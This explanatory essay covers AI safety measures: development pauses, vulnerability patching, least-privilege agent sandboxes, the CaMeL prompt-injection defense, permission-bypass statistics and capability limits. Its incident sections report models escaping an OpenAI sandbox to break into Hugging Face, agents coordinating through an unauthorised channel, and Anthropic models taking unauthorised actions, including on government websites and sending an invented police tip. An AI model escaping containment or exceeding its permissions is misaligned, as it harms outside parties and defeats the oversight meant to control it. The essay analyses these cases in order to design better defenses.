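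On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described three separate delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the essay's passage on pretraining in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and Johnson (2026) quoted the passage on release and internal use in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

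| What Anthropic delayed | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While the company continued testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

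The first delay affects a model that does not exist yet, and the other two affect models that Anthropic has already trained. Some press accounts conflated them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the training delay as a pause in release. Johnson's article opens by applying the six weeks to the public release and to employees' use, although the passage it quotes later does not give that period for either. According to Amodei, whether releases resume in January depends on the classifiers, the programs that recognise dangerous requests, but a reader could easily conclude that they will. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguished the training delay from the paused launches.

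The November delay to pretraining also differed from Anthropic's pause in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) says that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay.

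He called six weeks a substantial sacrifice, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, looked instead at how long the pause will delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that used its model to estimate a median delay of only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is paused. Both men could be right, because a company can lose ground to its rivals without much affecting when dangerous systems arrive.

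A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later phases of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but the staff moves are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Nolan reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work indefinitely, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. The delay did not hurt Anthropic much with investors, at least at first, since its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

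### How well defenders used the time

Critics of Project Glasswing point to the small number of repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintainers had confirmed repairs for 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws reported to them by 22 May, or about 6%. That count includes minor flaws; maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious ones, or about 14%.

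Anthropic has a good explanation for part of the low number of repairs. Many of its reports were recent, and by convention a finder waits 90 days before publishing a flaw so that the people responsible can repair it. The company also thought its count missed some repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them. But it accepted that the low number also reflected a real problem, because it was sending more reports to maintainers who already had too many.

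The interval was also shorter than the conventional 90 days. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period would have ended on 6 July, about a month after Fable 5 came out. Every flaw that Anthropic reported after announcing the project was therefore still within its 90 days when the public got a model with similar abilities. Safety at release had to depend on the safeguards, because defenders might not have finished their repairs.

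Organisations that could fix their own code made better use of the time. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Business customers using one of Anthropic's public models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, lacked people to check reports and write repairs. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits probably went towards writing repairs, but the funding still favoured running the model over paying the people who had to deal with its findings.

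Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting it achieved less than Anthropic claims, because attackers could have used another model. Mozilla's result counts against him, although the two versions of Firefox were not identical and a team may search harder the second time. There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview is better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, quotes the results of a test in which Anthropic gave two models flaws from an older version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Opus 4.6 had found those flaws itself, so the test is consistent with Schneier's claim about finding flaws, but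 it still gives a reason to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the test itself, but the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

### Who gets selected

The launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world. A practical reason for this is that a repair to Windows, Linux or a major browser protects everyone who uses it, including small firms outside Project Glasswing. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

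But partners keep some of the benefit for themselves. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and months of early access to the best available tool could help them against smaller competitors that had to wait. Waiting could also hurt businesses with their own unusual software, since nobody else will repair it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools, while about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion.

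Willison, an independent developer who was not among the trusted partners, thought the trade-off reasonable. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he found the risks credible and was willing to wait while trusted teams got ahead of them. His argument supports a temporary restriction, and it gets weaker the longer outsiders have to wait. The October programme partly meets the objection, because security teams can apply without an invitation, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Price is also less of a barrier, having fallen from $25 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers bill for use) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

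### How long the head start lasts

Defenders benefit from a restricted release only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. American rivals seem to have moved at least that fast. The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Google restricted its own model three months later.

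Those rivals limited access as well, so the defenders' head start outlasted Anthropic's lead. It would end as soon as one capable developer decided not to limit access. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If any developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without being on a list of approved users or subject to the safeguards on a company's servers. The graduates who copied GPT-2 ended OpenAI's staged release in much the same way.

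If defenders have a head start of 180 days, a flaw they report after day 90 may still be within its 90-day period when the rival model appears. Even a prompt repair does not protect anyone who has not installed it. The first few months are therefore much more valuable than the last few, which favours spending early on people who can check and repair flaws. The restriction still helps, because the later model cannot exploit flaws that defenders close in time.

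### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer could choose never to release its most powerful models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that this was under debate at both companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the best models internal and offer outsiders only products built with them, for work such as science and mathematics.

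OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Internal use reduces some risks, because criminals cannot simply buy access and the developer can switch the model off without cutting off millions of customers. But the main threat may not come from customers. A ban on public release would not have prevented July's break-in at Hugging Face, and an internal model may reach company systems that no customer's copy could. Thieves also have more reason to steal its weights, because they cannot get the same abilities any other way.

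Secrecy also makes internal models harder to check. Thousands of independent people test a public model and complain about its faults, but outsiders depend on what the company tells them about an internal one. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic has tried to make outsiders less dependent on its own account by giving evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access to its models much like an employee's. Amodei also wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. Such a law would require a check before internal use even if the company never planned to release the model.

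## Limiting what a system is allowed to touch

At every stage, someone has to decide which files, networks and accounts a system can use. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They called this rule least privilege and valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. For example, a faulty program that can write to only one folder cannot damage the files in others.

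Some of their other rules matter for agents too. Programs should start with no access, so that someone has to grant each right explicitly. The computer should check every attempt to use a resource. Programs should share as few components as possible, because a shared component can carry damage or information from one program to another.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program. The payroll program needs the same few files every month, so an administrator can list them once. An agent may get a different task every hour and discover only halfway through which files it needs. Administrators may be tempted to give it access to everything it might use, which defeats the purpose of limiting access. Agents can also grant others too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative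 control of the cloud account. The company's AI reviewer caught the mismatch.

### Following an upload through the checks

Suppose a company's agent writes a weekly sales summary and uploads it to the company's file store. The agent works in a sandbox, and its upload command has to stay within several limits, which different parts of the system enforce.

| Limit | Rule in this example | What enforces it |
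|---|---|---|
| Command rules | Uploads may run, mass deletions may not, and anything else needs approval | The agent program, which passes the model's commands to the computer |
| Allowed folders | The agent can read the sales folder but write only to its own working folder | The kernel, the core of the operating system |
| Network destinations | The agent can connect only to the file store | A firewall or proxy outside the sandbox |
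| Short-lived credential | The key expires after 15 minutes and can only add files to one folder | The file store's server |
| Spending cap | The agent can use at most $20 of paid services a day | The payment system of the company selling the services |
| Reversibility | A new file never replaces an old one, and deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | The file store's server |

The weekly upload passes every check. If the agent tried to attach the payroll file by mistake, the kernel would block access to it. If it tried to send the summary to a public website, the proxy would drop the connection. The company can also keep the key outside the sandbox and have the proxy add it to each approved request, so that the agent never has the key and cannot leak it.

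The command rules are the weakest of these limits because they usually depend on how a command is written, and a programmer can write the same operation in many ways. The kernel checks the operation itself, so an account with no right to delete is a stronger limit than a rule in the agent program against deletion commands. Command rules are still an easy way to protect against accidents. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at Nuro, a company that uses its coding agent, block the most dangerous commands in their settings, including those that delete a folder and everything inside it.

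A rule also has to cover commands that nobody anticipated. By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before every file change and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This doesn't work when an agent runs unattended. In recent versions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, unattended runs with no other setting refuse any command that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance, for example with an allow-rule. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that access should start at nothing, but an overnight run can stop because the developer forgot a permission.

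Reversible operations can have looser limits because a mistake does less harm. An agent could reorganise files freely if the server keeps the old versions, but still need approval to send an email. Spending caps guard against an agent repeating an individually harmless command thousands of times.

### The same upload can be routine or a leak

Fixed rules are predictable because the same command always gets the same result. An administrator can also read and test them before the agent starts. But a rule based only on the command and its destination doesn't account for why the agent is uploading a file or whether the file includes customers' names.

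Anthropic gives the example of a push, which copies code to a server. Code that belongs in a team's private repository should not end up in a public one, but the commands for the two may look almost the same. In one internal case, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A list of approved destinations would have stopped that, unless the agent needed the public site for other work and the company had to put it on the list.

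The administrator could write more detailed rules. With 5 kinds of data and 40 destinations, the administrator would have 200 combinations to decide. The computer would also need a reliable way to tell which kind of data is in each file. Copying and summarising make the data harder to classify, because a paragraph from a confidential contract may reappear in an ordinary-looking email.

### CaMeL

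One way to give fixed rules more context is to record where each piece of data came from and who may see it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built to do this for agents that read emails, web pages and other text an attacker might have written.

One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

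1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs an address from the notes, a second, "quarantined" language model reads them and returns the address in a fixed format. This model cannot use any tools.
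4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Anything the program computes from that value inherits the restrictions.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. For example, the policy might allow an email only if its recipient already has the right to read the attachment.

Instructions planted in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the notes. But an attacker could still replace Bob's address with their own, and the program would run as planned but send the document to the attacker. Simon Willison had proposed separating the two models in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels to address this remaining weakness. The attacker has no right to read the document, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user about it.

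On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with what its designers call provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens.

Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover because they conflict with the basic design. If a user says "do what this email asks", the privileged model would have to read the email to plan the work, which the design does not allow. A company whose agents mostly handle such requests would probably lose much more than seven points.

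CaMeL's provable guarantee covers only the flow of data and the use of tools, and it depends on somebody writing the right policies. It does not stop the quarantined model from repeating a false statement in a summary. CaMeL is a strong defense against prompt injection, but it protects much less against overeager actions because it treats the user's request and the plan made from it as trusted. If the privileged model misread "clean up old branches" and wrote a program to delete a colleague's work, the interpreter would run it unless a policy ruled it out.

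### How users loosen the limits

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would use it correctly as a matter of routine. Constant requests for permission don't meet that standard. Anthropic published figures for June 2026 on people who use its coding agent from the command line, where they type instructions as text:

- 49.5% of active users had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without asking.
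- 5% had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which can carry out almost any instruction, so in practice these rules permit nearly as much.
- 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

The 5% and 43% appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule wrote one broad enough to remove most of the protection. Anthropic says the share is growing by about one percentage point a week.

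Anthropic published these figures to support making its AI reviewer the default, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly the older arrangement worked. The figures also don't separate people who bypassed the checks on a machine holding company passwords from those who did so in a disposable sandbox, which is much safer. An allow-rule only removes a permission prompt, so any restrictions the kernel or a proxy places on the agent still apply.

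The numbers are still a bad sign for any safeguard that users can switch off. A company may begin with narrow permissions, but each interruption gives somebody a reason to widen them, with no gate or safety case for the change. Anthropic's newer mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the system run arbitrary code, though they apply again when the user leaves that mode. Administrators can also set the default for a whole organisation. Limits that employees cannot widen are more dependable, but someone must be available to grant reasonable exceptions, or employees will look for another tool.

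### OpenAI's sandbox fails

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in a software service that the sandbox shared with other parts of the research system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes human failures. An internal team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related fault in early July did not understand how serious the problem was. The company rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the models had found another way out.

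The models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July. By then, the models had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research system. They obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. The August repairs included stronger sandboxes and fewer standing privileges, which are rights an account holds all the time rather than only for a particular job. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned the network controls so that breaking into one task or supporting service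 would not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. On 18 August, many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks as it made these changes, the first time it had paused any part of development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

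Better monitoring might have prevented the worst of the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is a favourable test, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. But even a short warning would have been useful if somebody had stopped the models at once.

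### A missing limit at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents that summer had a simpler cause. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. The models therefore gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems without having to break out of the environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence.

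Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, which found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. So for months, the company had wrongly believed that a limit was in place, even though its own records contained evidence that it was not.

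Anthropic now wants test environments to block internet access by default and keep the keys for using the model outside the sandbox, and it wants someone to check this before every evaluation. In its internal hacking tests, an automated monitor can block an escape attempt before the command runs, end the task and alert a person. The company found further configuration errors in its sandboxes. Models had used some of them but had not compromised anything outside the sandboxes.

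The October disclosure showed why blocking accidental connections was not enough. Some evaluations deliberately gave models internet access to test how well they handled real tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models worked around restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on real websites, some run by US government agencies. One model sent an invented tip to a police department. Network permissions that let an agent visit a website do not necessarily stop it from filling in a form there.

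Anthropic described the impact as minimal and briefed the White House. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The scale is difficult to judge because, as *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes, the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected.

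Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. Rijo reports that those tools blocked every case in the disclosure. That is encouraging, although Anthropic already knew about those cases. In the meantime, the company cannot test how its models behave on the live web, where many customers will use them.

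### When the system can attack the limit

Unlike an ordinary program, a capable agent might look for flaws in the operating system that restricts it, especially when it cannot finish its task any other way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation behind the July incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to confirm that each task is solvable before a model attempts it.

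How much an extra barrier helps depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping a sandbox in any one run. Over 5,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Adding an independent second barrier that is equally hard to breach cuts the chance of escape to 1 in 100 million per run, or about 0.005% over all 5,000 runs.

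The chance of an escape rises to about 9% if agents can share what they find, as they did at OpenAI. One run might open a hole in the first barrier and leave it open, so that a later run needs to breach only the second. Two successes anywhere in the 5,000 runs would then be enough. This is a good reason to remove shared services and reset each sandbox completely between runs. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share few components matters more when the programs are actively looking for ways to communicate.

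A developer can also reduce how often a model tries to get past its barriers. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking evaluation more than a hundredfold. The July evaluation had left these out, along with customer protections such as Auto-review, OpenAI's AI reviewer. Anthropic advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, while the false statement may lead the model to think a real website is part of the simulation.

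A sandbox that contained one model may fail to contain a more capable one, so Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model should do this offline, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report any escape. The model may be the best tester available, but a misaligned model could find a flaw and not report it.

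## Limiting how capable or independent a system is

Permissions don't change the system itself, so a developer who doubts that the permissions will hold may also want to limit the system. Limits on capability restrict what the system can do at all, limits on independence restrict how much it does before a person has to make a decision, and limits on speed restrict how quickly one generation of systems can help build the next.

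These limits are separate, though people often confuse them. A system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but takes no actions. A self-driving car acts without human approval but can only drive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate capability from autonomy and access for this reason. A person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, and a fairly limited system can be hard to control once people connect it to important decisions.

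### Caps on computing power and memory

Computing power is the easiest thing to cap because engineers can count it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed holding an AGI to roughly human limits. They collected estimates of what the brain can do, including at most 10¹⁷ operations per second and 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and suggested restricting an AGI's processing, working memory and clock speed to match. They set the storage limit far below the brain's capacity, calling anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe. They worried about a system with permanent access to all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia, whose compressed text took up about 12 gigabytes at the time.

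The storage figure is outdated. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A 10-gigabyte cap would rule out today's best systems but still allow a model with 20 billion parameters, 13 times as many as GPT-2. A system with web access also doesn't need to store Wikipedia. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits are insufficient, because a system could think much better than a person without thinking faster, or could buy more computing power online.

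The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much higher, government-enforced caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*. The computation behind a model's output could total at most 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and a running system could use at most 10²⁰ per second. The per-second cap is 1,000 times the 2018 paper's upper estimate for a brain. The caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, but Aguirre accepts that they would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious harm.

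Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The chips would help with enforcement, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A chip could be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renewed its licence. The United States and China would both have to agree to the caps, because a developer could otherwise move its work abroad.

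The essay also explains how the caps could become obsolete. As chips improve, smaller and smaller clusters would reach the limit, so regulators would have to watch many more owners. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level every year, after three years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what previously took 27 times as much. A cap also restricts useful work along with dangerous work, since a large model for finding drugs uses the same kind of operations as one for hacking.

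### Removing dangerous material from training

A more selective method is to keep knowledge of dangerous subjects out of a model. Developers can try to remove this knowledge after training, but a small amount of further training often brings it back. Filtering the training data beforehand works better, at least in small models.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested data filtering with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used a classifier to find medical content. They removed whole documents from the training data for some models and only the medical tokens for others. Removing only the tokens kept more of the useful material around them.

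The researchers' largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for much larger ones.

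If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, so any knowledge removed from it also has to be hard to restore. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on biology with dangerous uses and found that the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens meant to restore the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during training. A model of 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. These results show that removal can make misuse more expensive, but not that it would be too expensive for a well-funded attacker. A model with web access may also look up what it never learned.

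Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also takes it away from people with good reasons to use it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative, in which developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. They can then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version with those parameters deleted. Anthropic makes a similar division with Fable and Mythos, but it uses safeguards around a single model instead of deleting parameters.

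### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried partial removal on a frontier-scale model in October 2026. The company had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody was deliberately teaching them to. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

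Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on this test for four models:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
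|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Without the removal, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than its predecessor's, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

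An attacker could also make up some of the difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would solve about 94% of them in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less.

Removal probably worked so much better in the medical experiments for two reasons. First, Rathi and Radford filtered their data from the start of training, whereas Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so anything K3 had learned about hacking was still there. Second, hacking overlaps with ordinary programming more than medicine overlaps with other subjects. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, find out why it crashes and write a program that triggers the crash already has much of the skill needed for hacking. Moonshot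 would have had to make the model worse at its main job to remove that as well.

Moonshot said it wanted only to keep open models from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal made a difference by that standard, because the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test and the released one did not. But an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead. Other open models will probably overtake both soon, since the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder.

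### Systems that advise and systems that act

A developer can also keep a system capable but limit its independence. Under the strictest limit, the system only gives advice. It might recommend a treatment or write a program, but a person decides whether to use the result. A planted instruction then cannot make the system delete a file directly, although a person may still follow bad advice.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of general intelligence from a large collection of AI services, without building one general agent that pursues long-term goals. One service might design a circuit, another test it and a third look for security flaws. Each would have a bounded task and limited time and resources. Some would help develop new services.

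The industry has since moved towards general models that can do all of these jobs. A company can still apply part of Drexler's idea by running each job in a separate session, with its own budget and no memory of the others. This is somewhat less efficient, because someone has to pass work between sessions when a task involves several of them. If the company has another AI system do this, the sessions together may behave much like the single agent they were meant to replace.

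Between a pure adviser and an unsupervised agent there are several intermediate levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out five in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role. For an agent that handles a company's invoices, they might work like this:

1. **Operator:** the employee does the work and asks the agent for help, such as finding an amount.
2. **Collaborator:** the employee and the agent share the work, and either can take over a step.
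3. **Consultant:** the agent leads but asks the employee for advice, for example about a disputed bill.
4. **Approver:** the agent does everything except payments above $1,000, which need the employee's consent.
5. **Observer:** the agent pays every invoice, and the employee can only watch or stop it.

An auditor could measure an agent's independence by counting how many commands it runs between human decisions and what share of the consequential ones a person approves. Permissions can enforce the chosen level of independence. For example, a payment system can refuse a transfer that lacks an employee's signature. But these counts are little evidence that the employee is paying attention. Someone who approves 500 payments a day without reading them is effectively an observer, even if their official role is approver.

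### Whether agents outcompete advisers

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that advisory systems would be less competitive than agents. An agent is faster and cheaper because it does not wait for a person. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because learning well involves choosing what to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. A system that has learned to make those choices would give better advice than one trained only to answer. Companies would therefore have good commercial reasons to build agents, whatever the risks.

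His claim about learning has held up well. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro improved in every field the company measured after much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting. This supports letting a system act during training, but it does not show that the finished system needs permission to pay invoices or change live software.

How much time a fully independent system saves depends on how often a person would otherwise have to intervene. Suppose an agent completes a job in 200 commands that take five seconds each, or about 17 minutes in total. If a person spends 20 seconds approving every command, the job takes 83 minutes. If only five commands have serious consequences and need approval, the job takes a little over 18 minutes, provided the person is there to answer, so full independence would save less than two minutes. Independence matters much more in work such as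 high-speed trading, where even one approval would take too long, or overnight, when nobody is available.

Branwen's argument also assumes that companies that keep people involved will lose out to competitors. Many programmers bypass permission checks, which gives this assumption some support. But a company also pays for its agents' mistakes, and the law could make it pay more. Keep the Future Human proposes strict liability, which applies even without negligence, for developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, which would make advisory systems more commercially attractive.

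The best reply to Branwen is that a highly capable system does not have to be given much authority. An agent could work independently all night in a sandbox, writing and testing a repair, then submit it in the morning for an engineer to accept or reject. The company would get most of the benefit of an agent while a person still controlled changes to the live system.

This reply weakens as the systems improve. The engineer may eventually be unable to judge a repair that nobody on the team could have written, and may accept it because the last hundred repairs worked. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people could gradually lose meaningful control through this kind of dependence, without any single disaster. A customer can also turn an adviser back into an agent by writing a short program that carries out whatever it recommends. A limit on independence therefore has to cover the whole system in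 use, including the software around the model.

### Requirements that tighten as the properties combine

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, combines limits on capability and independence in one scheme. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. A system has strong autonomy if it carries out many-step tasks, or takes complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, can do tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

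| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | An approved estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
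| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In February 2025 the institute put OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2 because it was general and had expert-level reasoning but little autonomy. Many of today's coding agents would probably belong in tier 3, since they also work for hours without much supervision. Tier 3 requires a formal proof that nobody can yet give for such systems, so in practice the scheme would ban them. The institute expects AI to help by writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. It also argues that narrower or less autonomous tools could deliver almost all of AGI's benefits, including safer roads and new medicines.

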